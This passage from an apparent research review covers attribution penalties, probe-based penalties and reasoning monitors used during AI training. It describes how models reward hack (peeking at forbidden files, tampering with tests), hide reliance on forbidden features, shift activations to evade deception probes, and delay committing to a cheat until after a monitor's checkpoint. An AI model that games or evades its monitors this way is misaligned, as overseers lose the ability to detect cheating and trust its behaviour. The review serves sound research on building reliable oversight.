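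Some of the companies' methods don't carry over. A vendor can't substitute a fairer-looking copy or swap the model after an audit if the people responsible for a filter compute the explanations themselves, on the deployed agent and for every action. Both become possible again if the vendor supplies the explanations or if the only check takes place before release, though cryptographic proofs about the deployed model are one possible defense against the swap. The developer of a large language-model agent may also have only a few dozen checkpoints to choose from, many of them from the same run and probably similar to one another, whereas Sharma and colleagues could train small models on tables of data in seconds.

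In all of these studies, a person decided what the explanation should look like and searched for it. The studies show that selection can produce policies or explanations that pass, but they don't show that an agent would find such a policy itself.

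## Training a model under an attribution penalty

In the fairwashing studies, a person looked through finished candidates for one whose explanation would pass. A penalty on explanations during training shapes the model more finely, because every update moves its weights to lower the combined task error and penalty. Experiments with such penalties are the closest direct evidence on whether ordinary training, with nobody designing the outcome, produces a model that stops using a forbidden feature or one whose explanations merely stop showing it.

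### The first attribution penalties

In the method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, annotators mark the input features that should be irrelevant to each training example. Training then minimizes

task error + λ · Σ over examples n and features d of ( Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

plus a standard penalty on large weights. Aₙd is 1 for a forbidden feature and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. The penalty grows when a small change to a forbidden feature would change the log-probabilities.

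The penalty is weakest on borderline cases, where a forbidden feature could most easily change the decision. With two classes, the slope it penalizes equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of the model's underlying score, where p is the probability of the first class. At p = 0.5 this is zero, however strongly the score depends on the forbidden feature.

The penalty still worked well in the experiments. In one, a network identified handwritten digits in pictures that had a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, the network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures. With a penalty on the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

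Randomizing the square is a good test for gaming, though Ross and colleagues weren't looking for it, because a network that still relied on the square without the attribution showing it would have failed. However, gaming the penalty would have gained this network little, because the digit alone was enough to find the answer.

In another experiment, they trained a series of networks and penalized each one for using the parts of the picture that earlier networks had used. The second network did not rely on the square, even without any annotation, but by the last round some networks were using it again. This was visible in their gradients, so it wasn't gaming, but it suggests that a soft penalty can fail once it covers most of the useful information.

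The reward that Rezazadeh and colleagues designed for agents that divide radio capacity is closer to an action filter, because it puts SHAP values into reinforcement learning. It converts the sizes of the SHAP values α₁, …, α_L into shares and rewards low entropy, which means concentrated shares:

pᵢ = exp(|αᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(|αⱼ|)

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

bonus = 1 / (largest H in the batch)

The agents did their job better with this bonus. For the network that needed the fastest responses, the median delay fell from 3.5 to 1.9 milliseconds. But the researchers did not forbid any features, and they did not test whether the agents could earn the bonus without becoming more decisive in any useful sense.

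Under the formula, an agent might raise its bonus simply by making its allocations swing more widely, because the SHAP values here explain how much capacity it allocates. Suppose the three features have SHAP values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in every case, which gives a bonus of 0.94. If all three values quadruple, their relative importance stays the same, but the bonus rises to 1.50. The ordinary reward for good allocations would limit such swings, and nothing in the results shows that the agent did this.

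### When the explanation changes but the reliance stays

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tried to produce gaming and succeeded. They trained text classifiers with a penalty on attention to forbidden words. A developer who really wanted the classifier to ignore those words might have added the same penalty.

The clearest result comes from a task where the correct answer depended entirely on pronouns. The language model BERT was right 72.8% of the time without the pronouns and every time with them. When the pronouns were included, at least one of its attention components put 99.7% of its attention on them. After BERT was trained with the penalty, no component put more than 0.001% of its attention on them, yet the model was still right 99.9% of the time, which it could not have achieved without using the pronouns.

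The researchers set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero in a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word before it applies attention. Accuracy stayed above 99%, so the information had already spread to neighbouring words. Other models amplified the internal signal from the forbidden words to make up for the low attention. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights sometimes learned different workarounds, so a check designed for one might miss another.

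The explanations also misled people. Three graduate students reviewed predictions of whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician, in data where gender helped predict the answer. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the penalized model's, although both models used gender and were about 96% accurate.

Not every model could get around the penalty. In a task where the forbidden words were the only useful ones, BERT's accuracy stayed at about 91%, but a smaller recurrent network's fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to stay accurate while avoiding the penalty. If so, getting around it may become easier as models grow.

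Similar gaming can happen without anyone intending it. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) examines a common technique that penalises a classifier when its attributions differ from the words that people marked as good reasons. The attributions used in training came to match those words, but attributions computed by other methods hardly changed, which suggests that the classifier had satisfied the penalty without relying much more on the marked words. The result depended heavily on which attribution method was used in training, and a penalty on attention in the network's top layer was among the easiest to satisfy in this way.

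This suggests an easy check using an attribution method that wasn't used in training to explain the trained model. The check isn't conclusive, because attribution methods often disagree even about models that weren't trained to satisfy any of them.

### Penalizing reliance on a concept

An attention weight describes one step of the model's computation, so information can reach the output by another route. Fel and colleagues instead penalize how the output responds when a concept changes inside the model. They split the model at a chosen layer. The encoder, f, turns the input x into a list of activations z = f(x), and the readout, s, turns those activations into a score. The loss adds a penalty on the average squared attribution to the task error R:

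L = R + λ · E[ν(z, v)²]

E is the average over examples, and v is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept. The attribution ν measures how much the score depends on movement along v. Three of the seven versions they tried are:

gradient: ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩

gradient × input: ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ · ⟨z, v⟩

shuffle: ν = s(z with another example's amount of the concept) − s(z)

The angle brackets denote the inner product, so ⟨z, v⟩ is the amount of the concept in the activations. For a résumé screener, the shuffle version would replace the model's internal value for one applicant's gender with its value for another applicant's and measure the change in the score.

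The result depends heavily on the direction v. Fel and colleagues usually set v to the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. A probe's direction can be used instead, but probes are built to detect a concept and may favour units with little other variation over the units through which the concept has its effect. Suppose the concept raises each of two internal units by 1, and the first unit's variance from other sources is four times the second's. The best linear probe weights the units 1/4 and 1. A readout with weights 4 and −1 has no dependence along the probe's direction, since 4 · 1/4 − 1 · 1 = 0, but its score still changes by 4 − 1 = 3 when the concept appears. In one experiment with fixed activations, using the difference of averages led to about 90% accuracy in the worst-performing group, compared with about 80% for a probe.

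The paper gives a strong guarantee when the activations are fixed and the readout is linear. If some readout achieves the lowest possible task error without using v, then any positive λ makes training favor such a readout. Avoiding v lowers the penalty without increasing task error, so gaming has no benefit. The guarantee fails once training can also change the encoder, because training can then move the concept away from v.

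### Five levels of monitoring

After training against a concept direction, the developer needs to check whether a detector can still find the concept. The answer depends on how much of the original detector may change, so Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels.

| Level | Detector used after training | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | The concept where it was before |
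| L2 | A linear probe refitted at the same layer | The concept in a new direction |
| L3 | A nonlinear probe refitted at the same layer | The concept in a nonlinear code |
| L4 | A probe at a different layer | The concept before or after the penalized layer |
| L5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Signs of the concept outside the trained model |

Success at L5 does not show whether the trained model still represents the concept. All five levels test whether somebody can read the concept, not whether the model uses it, so Fel and colleagues measure behaviour separately.

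Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

### Birds, chest X-rays and agreement with the user

The bird classifier's training set contained 2,066 birds, all on backgrounds that matched their labels. The test set showed each of 256 other birds on both backgrounds. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and background.

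Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training. When the penalty acted on the last layer and training could change the whole network, it rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version of the penalty. These results are strong because the test changed the background and did not rely on the penalized attribution. A classifier that still used the background without the attribution showing it would have failed on the mismatched pictures.

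Results for the detectors varied more. Three versions of the penalty, including the plain gradient, left the original probe's AUROC near 1. The most accurate versions pushed it towards chance, and a refitted nonlinear probe also failed. At an earlier layer, the penalties gave somewhat lower accuracy, between 85.9% and 93.8%, but all kept the original probe's AUROC at 0.98 or above.

Reliance can also follow a conditional rule. Fel and colleagues used pictures of golf balls to train a readout to rely on the tee if there was one and on the ball otherwise. In pictures with a tee, masking the tee lowered the readout's score by about 27%, while masking the ball lowered it by about 7%. A filter for an assistant would need rules of this form, such as one that lets a web page determine an action only if the user has delegated the task to that page.

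The chest X-ray experiment concerned pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognize the treatment instead of the disease. The researchers trained a readout on 1,152 images in which the drain and the collapsed lung always occurred together. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same readout trained on balanced data. A penalty based on drain labels closed most of the gap.

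They then used a language model to pick out suspicious internal features, without telling it which images contained drains. In several cases, penalizing the resulting directions matched or exceeded the balanced result, so a developer may not need to know every forbidden reason in advance. But the researchers still used drain labels on 100 validation patients to choose the settings. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. They also kept the encoder fixed, so the concept's internal representation could not shift during training.

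The third set of experiments dealt with sycophancy, here a language model's tendency to give up an answer when the user objects. Fel and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO made the model more sycophantic, although a language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

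With a gradient × input penalty, sycophancy stayed near its pre-DPO level, and the model kept nearly all its gains on general benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other versions of the penalty, including shuffle, did not work well here, although shuffle had been among the best in the bird experiment. A version's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

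The original sycophancy direction detected sycophancy slightly less well, with its AUROC falling from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe still detected it perfectly. The behavioural measure only covered giving in when a user challenges an answer to a multiple-choice question. The penalized direction came from similar conversations, so the result doesn't show whether flattery or agreement with a user's opinions also decreased.

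### Why a blocked concept comes back

The concept escaped in three ways. It moved to a new direction, disappeared from the layer, or persisted in a nonlinear code. A small linear network is enough to explain the first. Suppose the target depends on a permitted feature x_c and a forbidden feature x_b:

y = β_c x_c + β_b x_b

The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder computes z = Wx. A projection P then removes the direction a, which at first holds everything the encoder writes about x_b. In effect, this is an extremely strong penalty on one direction. The readout w gives the prediction

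ŷ = wᵀPWx

Let W_b be the column of W that carries x_b into the hidden units, and let the loss be half the squared error. Proposition 1 in the paper covers the general case, and here it follows in four steps:

1. The error on one example is δ = ŷ − y. Changing W_b changes the prediction through wᵀP, in proportion to x_b, so the gradient of the average loss is Pw · E(δx_b).
2. Training moves against the gradient, so dW_b/dt = −Pw · E(δx_b).
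3. Immediately after the projection, the model still uses x_c correctly but has lost x_b. Its error is δ = −β_b x_b, so E(δx_b) = −β_b.
4. Therefore dW_b/dt = β_b · Pw.

The projection prevents any change along a, so the old encoding stays where it was. A new encoding grows along Pw, the direction through which the readout already receives the permitted feature. Its initial growth rate doesn't depend on its size, so it grows at full speed from the start.

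For example, let β_c = 1 and β_b = 0.8, and suppose each feature has its own hidden unit. The projection removes the second unit, which leaves Pw = (1, 0). One training step of size 0.1 then adds 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.08 of the forbidden feature to the first unit, which restores a tenth of the original reliance. Training to convergence restores all of it.

The factor E(δx_b) measures how much the forbidden feature could still reduce the error, which is the payoff premise in mathematical form. In the small network, x_b contains information that x_c lacks, so it can still reduce the error until the network relies on it again. In the bird images, a classifier can instead learn to recognize the birds. It then no longer needs the background, and training pushes it less to encode the background again. This probably explains why worst-group accuracy rose even when the researchers kept the penalized direction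 fixed and the encoding of the background moved away from it.

Reliance on the forbidden feature also depends on the length of training. If x_b is strongly correlated with x_c, the model first recovers most of its performance through both features and only later shifts weight back to the forbidden one. In a simplified version of the network with a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the right moment leaves reliance at 53% of its original level, with only 2% of the extra error remaining. Longer training removes the remaining error by restoring full reliance.

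In deeper networks like those used for language models, every block before the projection receives a similar push. The sycophancy experiment is consistent with this. Copying just five adjacent blocks from around the penalized layer into the ordinary DPO model recovered about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy.

### Following the concept as it moves

An obvious response is to recompute the concept's direction throughout training. In the bird experiments, the researchers did this with pictures of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. With these pairs, they could measure the background's current direction without using the bird labels.

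With the direction refreshed every 50 training steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. Before that refresh, the penalty had acted on the old direction while the background gained influence along a new one. The refresh moved the penalty onto the new direction, and both the background's encoding and its effect on the score dropped sharply. Each refresh also removed some information the classifier had been using, which raised the error and renewed the pressure to encode the background elsewhere. But the new encoding had little time to grow in 50 steps, and its peak was lower after each refresh.

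With 5,000 steps between refreshes, the background had time to regain its influence, and accuracy dropped more sharply after each refresh before recovering. The right interval depends on how fast the concept can move, which depends on the learning rate and how useful the concept still is.

But following the concept more closely can make it hard for a linear probe to detect while the network keeps using it. In a small nonlinear network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction of a forbidden feature that gave information about the answer that no other feature did. In one run, when they recomputed the direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, the feature returned in a form that a linear probe could read. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, yet the network was right 80% of the time immediately after a new removal. The best possible accuracy was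 80.6% with the feature and 65.2% without it, so the network must still have been using it.

The network still stored the forbidden feature, but as a product with a permitted one. Suppose the forbidden feature x_b and a permitted feature c are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network stores h = x_b · c. The average of h is zero for both values of x_b, so no linear probe can recover x_b from h alone. But a later layer that also receives c can compute h · c = x_b · c² = x_b and recover the forbidden feature exactly. The trained network's encoding was only approximately a product, but a nonlinear probe could recover the forbidden feature from it almost perfectly.

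In a similar experiment, which the researchers ran five times, the hidden code already took over with a refresh every 20 steps, so no refresh interval is safe in every setup. When they removed the later nonlinear layer, the network could no longer use the code, and its accuracy fell to chance.

The background survived the LEACE erasure in the bird classifier in the same way. LEACE made the average activations equal for land and water backgrounds, but the activations still varied around those averages in different patterns, which later layers could decode. These cases all involved removing the concept from the activations, whereas a reliance penalty lets the encoder keep it as long as the readout doesn't depend on it. In the bird experiments, the penalties at that same layer left the background readable by the original probe.

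Erasure, the remaining escape route, does not break the rule against using the background, but it can deprive the developer of a monitor. It arises because gradient × input multiplies the readout's slope by the amount of the concept, so training can reduce the attribution by shrinking either factor. Shrinking the slope makes the readout stop using the background, while shrinking the amount makes the encoder stop representing it. Fel and colleagues could prevent erasure by stopping the penalty from updating the encoder through the amount. The plain gradient does not include the amount, which helps explain why penalizing it left the original probe intact.

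### How far the evidence reaches

In these reliance experiments, a detector's failure was a poor guide to a classifier's behaviour. The classifiers with the least readable backgrounds were among the best at ignoring them, while Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers had nearly perfect explanations but still used the forbidden words. The difference seems to lie mainly in whether a classifier could stay accurate without the forbidden input. The bird classifier could get every answer right from the bird alone, whereas Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks in which giving up the forbidden words reduced accuracy. The type of explanation also matters, because attention misses more of the routes by which an input can affect the output than a measure of how the output responds does.

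Most of the favourable results come from Goodfire, which develops this kind of training and has an interest in its success, but its paper reports the failures in detail and tests behaviour separately from the penalty. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models and much longer training runs.

The reliance experiments used image classifiers and language models trained on fixed pairs of answers, not agents under an action filter. The same paper's experiments on reward hacking and harmful answers come closer to that setting, but they penalize signs of a concept in the model's output, not the model's reliance on the concept.

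An attribution penalty lets the training algorithm calculate exactly how to change each weight to improve the explanation. An action filter that only approves or refuses would give the agent one bit of information per attempt, so a workaround may take longer to find. But an agent can influence its own future inputs, for example by choosing which web pages to open or what to write in its notes, so it may have ways around the filter that a bird classifier lacks.

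No published experiment appears to have trained an agent under a filter that checks an attribution for each action and then changed the forbidden part of the input to see whether the agent still depended on it. How far the penalty's effect extends in such agents can so far only be inferred from simpler models.

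## Training against probes and reasoning monitors

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents against other measurements of the agents' internal states, mostly probe scores, although some in the field think nobody should train on such signals. In many of these experiments, the agent can earn its reward by a forbidden route. But a probe score shows only whether a concept is present, not whether the action depended on it, so success with a probe penalty doesn't show that a filter on reasons would work.

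### A puzzle with a forbidden file

In the number puzzle from Fel and colleagues, a language model with 9 billion parameters can succeed honestly or by opening a forbidden file. A correct solution on the nth attempt earns a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n (1 for the first attempt, 0.9 for the second), and failure earns nothing. The model opened the file in about 15% of runs before training and in 100% within ten updates of ordinary training.

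The penalty used the highest score, M, that a linear detector gave to any word or symbol in a run. Fel and colleagues compared each run with the others in its group of 32:

adjusted reward = r − λ · (M − average M) / (standard deviation of M)

Suppose two runs succeed on the first attempt and each earn a reward of 1. With λ at its full value of 0.4, a run that scores one standard deviation above the group's average ends up with 0.6, and a run one standard deviation below it ends up with 1.4. The penalty therefore favors one method over another even when the task rewards both equally. However, λ shrinks as the rewards in a group become more alike, and it reaches zero when they are all the same. If every run succeeded on the first attempt by peeking, the penalty would no longer discourage peeking, so it has to work before training reaches that point.

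Penalizing the model based on the detector nearly stopped peeking within about ten updates and raised honest solving to 96–98%. A penalty on a random direction made no difference, so the effect came from what the detector measured. Discarding runs with peeking, instead of penalizing them, worked in only one of three tries.

The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles, with the best move stored in another forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess.

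| Model | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on the number puzzle | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate, frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

A model that had learned to peek at the file of numbers also peeked at the file of chess moves, and a model that had learned not to peek looked at neither.

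These are good results because the researchers counted opened files instead of relying on the detector's output. But a log of file accesses would also have caught every peek. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the training method works on problems where nobody can check the answer.

### Two ways to lower a score

Training can lower an agent's average score by changing what the agent writes and does, or by changing the activations that the same text produces. Write S(τ) for the score of a run τ and π(τ) for the probability that the agent produces that run. In simplified form, the gradient of the average score with respect to the agent's weights is

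∇E[S] = E[ S(τ) · ∇log π(τ) ] + E[ ∇S(τ) ]

The log π term makes low-scoring runs more likely. The ∇S(τ) term lowers a run's score without changing the run. Subtracting the score from the reward as a plain number uses only the log π term, while letting gradients pass through the score uses both.

On the number puzzle, both versions stopped the peeking but affected the probe very differently. Fel and colleagues passed the same stored runs through each trained model and applied the original probe, which had started with a balanced accuracy of 0.98 (0.5 is chance). Its accuracy fell to 0.57 after 150 updates with gradients through the score, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other variants. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 on all of them, so the information was still there, but no longer where the original probe measured it.

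An earlier and much smaller test supports the same conclusion. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to reply less offensively to offensive comments. In one arm, they used a probe only to choose which of several answers the model should prefer. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98. In another arm, they included the probe's score in the loss while the model trained on toxic comments. This penalty hardly reduced toxicity (35% of replies were toxic, compared with 38% without it), and the probes used in training became slightly less accurate. The study is weak evidence on its own because it had one run per condition and noisy results.

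### Why one frozen probe failed and another worked

Libon and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* that training against a frozen probe fails. That seems to contradict Fel and colleagues, who got some of their best results from a frozen scoring model.

Libon and colleagues started with two language models that comply with harmful requests, one because it had never learned to refuse and one because somebody had removed its tendency to refuse. A probe on the activations was the only signal against harmful answers. A second term kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary requests. For an answer with activations h, a linear probe computes z(h) = w · h + b, with positive values meaning "harmful", and the training loss for each word or symbol was

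max(0, 1 + z(h))

so the loss disappears once z is −1 or lower. With a frozen probe it went to zero. The answers, however, still scored above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much an answer helps with a harmful request.

Libon and colleagues found that the activations in their models had shifted, so the scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones crossed the probe's fixed boundary. Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training shifts all activations by the same amount in the direction opposite to w, the averages might become −2 and −6. A typical harmful answer then has no loss, but the gap between harmful and harmless answers is unchanged and the model can still write both.

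Refitting the probe removes the benefit of such a shift. If the new boundary again lies halfway between the two groups, the averages return to 2 and −2. Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every training step by passing the same labelled answers through the current model, and the probe's direction turned by up to 90 degrees during training. With these updates, harmfulness fell substantially while general ability stayed close to its original level. In a separate experiment on a reasoning model, they trained against probes for dishonesty. On a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe.

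The selected models no longer gave harmful help, so this isn't gaming as defined here. But they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and their other responses were sometimes odd. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as a word for a very tasty dish. Others produced broken text. A probe penalty discourages bad answers but doesn't specify what the model should say instead.

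The two findings are compatible because the studies froze different things. Libon and colleagues froze only the probe. It scored activations from the model being trained, and gradients passed through the score. Fel and colleagues froze both the probe and the whole network that computed the activations, so a given text always got the same score and the model could lower its penalty only by writing something else.

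| Whose activations are scored | Gradients through the score | What training can change directly | Original probe after the number puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | yes | its text and its activations | 0.57 |
| The agent's own | no | its text | 0.87–0.90 |
| A separate frozen model's | no | its text | 0.87–0.90 |

Fel and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the harmfulness experiment with the same models and data. A fixed probe with gradients again did badly, lowering harmfulness only from about 0.70 to 0.53–0.62. Refitting the probe lowered harmfulness to 0.16 in one model and 0.19 in the other, taking the best version of each that kept its general ability and still answered most harmless questions. With a frozen scoring model and no gradients through the policy's activations, harmfulness fell to 0.01 in both.

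Refitting the training probe improved behaviour but did not keep the original probe reliable as a monitor. Its AUROC dropped from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers refitted the training probe. When they used the same probe only as a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86. They also took a method that left the activations alone and added only the gradient through the policy's own probe score. This lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in the other. They ran each setting only once, but the results agree across two models and with the number puzzle.

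In both papers, a freshly fitted linear probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before training. The small network, by contrast, came to encode a forbidden feature in a form that no linear probe could detect when updates were frequent. There, the researchers kept deleting the feature while the task still required it, whereas a model that writes answers can write less harmful ones instead of hiding the harmfulness.

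Freezing the scorer can make a model's answers worse. When Fel and colleagues continued the training for 400 updates on one model and 1,000 on the other, the original probe still worked and harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But the answers to harmful requests became long moralizing speeches or strings of refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Training could not change the activations directly, so it changed the text instead. Passing gradients through the score was no better. One model's answers degenerated into gibberish, and after 400 updates the original probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

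A separate frozen model also has a limit that matters more for an explanation filter, which is that it can read what the agent wrote but not what the agent's decision depended on. For a rule such as "do not write harmful content", a designer can therefore score the frozen model's activations, which training cannot change. For a rule such as "do not use gender", the designer has to measure the agent itself, which training does change.

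### Coding agents that can cheat

If gradients were the only problem, a designer could keep the probe and train without passing gradients through it. Two groups have tested this on coding agents and got conflicting results. Coding agents usually reward hack (earn the reward in a way the designers didn't intend) by tampering with the tests or writing code that passes only the visible ones.

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained models against deception detectors in a coding task where such hacking arises on its own. They distinguish three outcomes. The model may stay honest. It may cheat and write text that doesn't trigger the detector, typically by including a justification for the cheat. Or it may cheat while its activations change so that the detector no longer responds. In their experiments, the activations drifted during reinforcement learning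 with or without a penalty, and the penalty itself encouraged only the change in the text. They also argue on theoretical grounds that this is expected when training adjusts only the probabilities of runs. The formula above suggests why, since without the term ∇S(τ) nothing directly rewards a change in the score of a fixed text.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reached a different conclusion with a smaller model and ten runs per condition. With an ordinary reward penalty, most runs still ended in hacking. The model first exploited errors the probe had made from the start. Its activations shifted only after hacking was already common, so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. They conclude that a penalty in the reward is enough to encourage this shift.

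The disagreement is about the cause, which can't be determined from the formula because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. An update that makes some runs more likely will also change the activations somewhat, and those changes can add up over hundreds of updates. Whatever the cause, leaving out the gradient slows the decay of a fixed probe, as it did on the number puzzle, but somebody running a filter still needs to check the probe and perhaps refit it.

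In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the internal states of a coding model and used the detector's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning. With a strong penalty, the share of cheats among the solutions that passed fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed.

The detector's training examples may be part of the explanation. Jiang and colleagues labelled every attempt to cheat as cheating, whether or not it succeeded. If only successful cheats are labelled that way, the detector learns to treat failed attempts as acceptable behaviour. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.65 at telling attempted cheats from other runs, compared with 0.96 or more for detectors trained on all attempts. Random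 guessing scores 0.5, so a detector scoring 0.13, if used as a penalty, would often have favoured agents that tried to cheat and failed.

The examples also came from the same model and the same kind of task. Wong and colleagues trained most of their probes on other tasks. When they trained probes on hacking from the task itself, the penalty suppressed the hacking, although the activations still drifted in runs that presented the training data in a new order. Familiar examples can't fully explain the difference, though, because Fel and colleagues stopped the peeking even with a direction taken from unrelated software problems. Their puzzle had an easy honest solution, whereas Wong and colleagues' model could solve only about a third of its problems when hacking took hold.

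A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it prevented hacking and preserved performance. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the correct verdicts. These matched or beat real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy on both measures. As with repeated tries, recurring errors are more dangerous than random ones, because the agent can learn to exploit them during training. An explanation filter that is 95% accurate on untrained agents could therefore turn out worse than one that is 70% accurate, if the more accurate filter's errors follow a pattern.

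### When the penalty produced honest models

Taufeeque and colleagues found that models could stay honest when two settings were both high enough. One is the weight of the detector penalty. The other is the strength of KL regularization, which penalizes the trained policy for moving away from the model it started from. Put together, training of this kind maximizes roughly

E[ r − α · S ] − β · KL(π, π₀)

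where r is the task reward, S the detector's score, α the weight of the penalty, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the regularization. The KL term measures how differently the two models distribute their probability over possible outputs.

It makes sense that both matter. If α is too small, the reward for cheating exceeds the penalty even when the detector catches it. If β is too small, the model can move to text, and probably to activations, very different from the examples the detector learned from. A high β keeps the model close to where the detector was accurate. This works only if the starting model is reasonably honest, and a β that is too high would also prevent the model from learning the task. Finding the right values requires experiments on each task and an independent way to tell whether the model cheats.

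A deception detector can be a useful training signal, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Depending on the settings, the same method produced either honest models or models that evaded the detector.

### A score of zero

Monitors can also read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalizing visible reasoning can hide misconduct without ending it. Losing this evidence is also a concern outside the laboratory. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

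Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, penalized a model according to how early its reasoning committed to its final answer, not how the reasoning was worded. The model wrote short programs and saw one of the tests that each program had to pass. The easiest cheat was to write a program that returned the answer this test expected, which a model can decide to do before it reasons at all. The penalty should therefore fall mainly on cheats.

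To compute the score, they cut the reasoning off after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its length. At each cut, a copy of the model from just before the update had to give an answer immediately, four times. If cⱼ is the share of these answers that match the program the model eventually wrote, the score is a weighted average:

ψ = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ, with weights that add up to 1

A version that needed less compute used only the cut at 25%. Zhou and Tao ran each version three times, changing only the random seed. All six runs ended training with a median score of exactly zero. Held-out tests showed that the runs had learned something very different from what these scores suggested.

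| Version of the score | Run | Passed the visible test but failed a held-out one | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 1 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five cuts | 3 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One cut | 1 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One cut | 2 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One cut | 3 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

In three of the six runs, the model cheated in around nine programs out of ten, nearly as often as in a run without any penalty (98%), even though all six runs looked successful judging by the penalty alone. The average score was no more helpful than the median, since among the runs with one cut, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average.

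In the cheating runs, the reasoning typically began with general remarks about planning, and the model settled on the cheat only after the point where the score was taken. This drew little penalty, because the penalty applied only to answers in which the model committed earlier than the group average. If it committed equally late in all eight answers in a group, none was penalized, whether honest or not.

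The six runs prove that the same reading can go with very different behaviour, but they are far too few to show how often each outcome occurs or which version of the score is better. The runs also used weak KL regularization, a setting in which Taufeeque and colleagues often saw cheating, so stronger regularization might have changed the proportions. The score measured a habit that tends to go with cheating, not cheating itself. Many explanation filters have the same weakness. For example, a filter may use the share of an attribution that goes to the user's request as a sign that nobody else determined the action.

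Zhou and Tao also trained three runs against an activation probe, and all three ended with 95–97% cheating. These results are weak evidence about using probes as a penalty, because the probe never worked during training. It had learned from activations at the end of the program, where it had some ability to tell cheats from honest solutions (an AUROC of 0.775). During the runs, however, the software applied it after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully, and there it gave a score of about one in a billion from the first recorded step. The fault was easy to miss because the probe had passed its earlier test and a low score was the desired result. Testing the probe on a few known cheats at the new position would have exposed the fault before training began.

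## When gaming pays better than complying

Penalties on attributions and probe scores produced honest models in some experiments and evasive ones in others. One reason is that the third premise, payoff, requires gaming policies to score better than honest ones, and whether they do depends on the task as well as the filter.

### What each option earns

Let C be the average reward of the best honest policy that training can reach. Let G be what a gaming policy would earn if getting past the filter were free. The cost of getting past it, h, covers any loss of performance and any penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gaming pays better only if

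G − h > C

Suppose a coding agent can honestly solve every problem, so C = 1. Undetected cheating also earns 1, but the agent has to write a misleading justification for the cheat, which subtracts 0.1. Gaming then earns 0.9, less than honesty. If the agent can honestly solve only 60% of the problems, C falls to 0.6 and gaming earns more, even though the filter and the cheat haven't changed.

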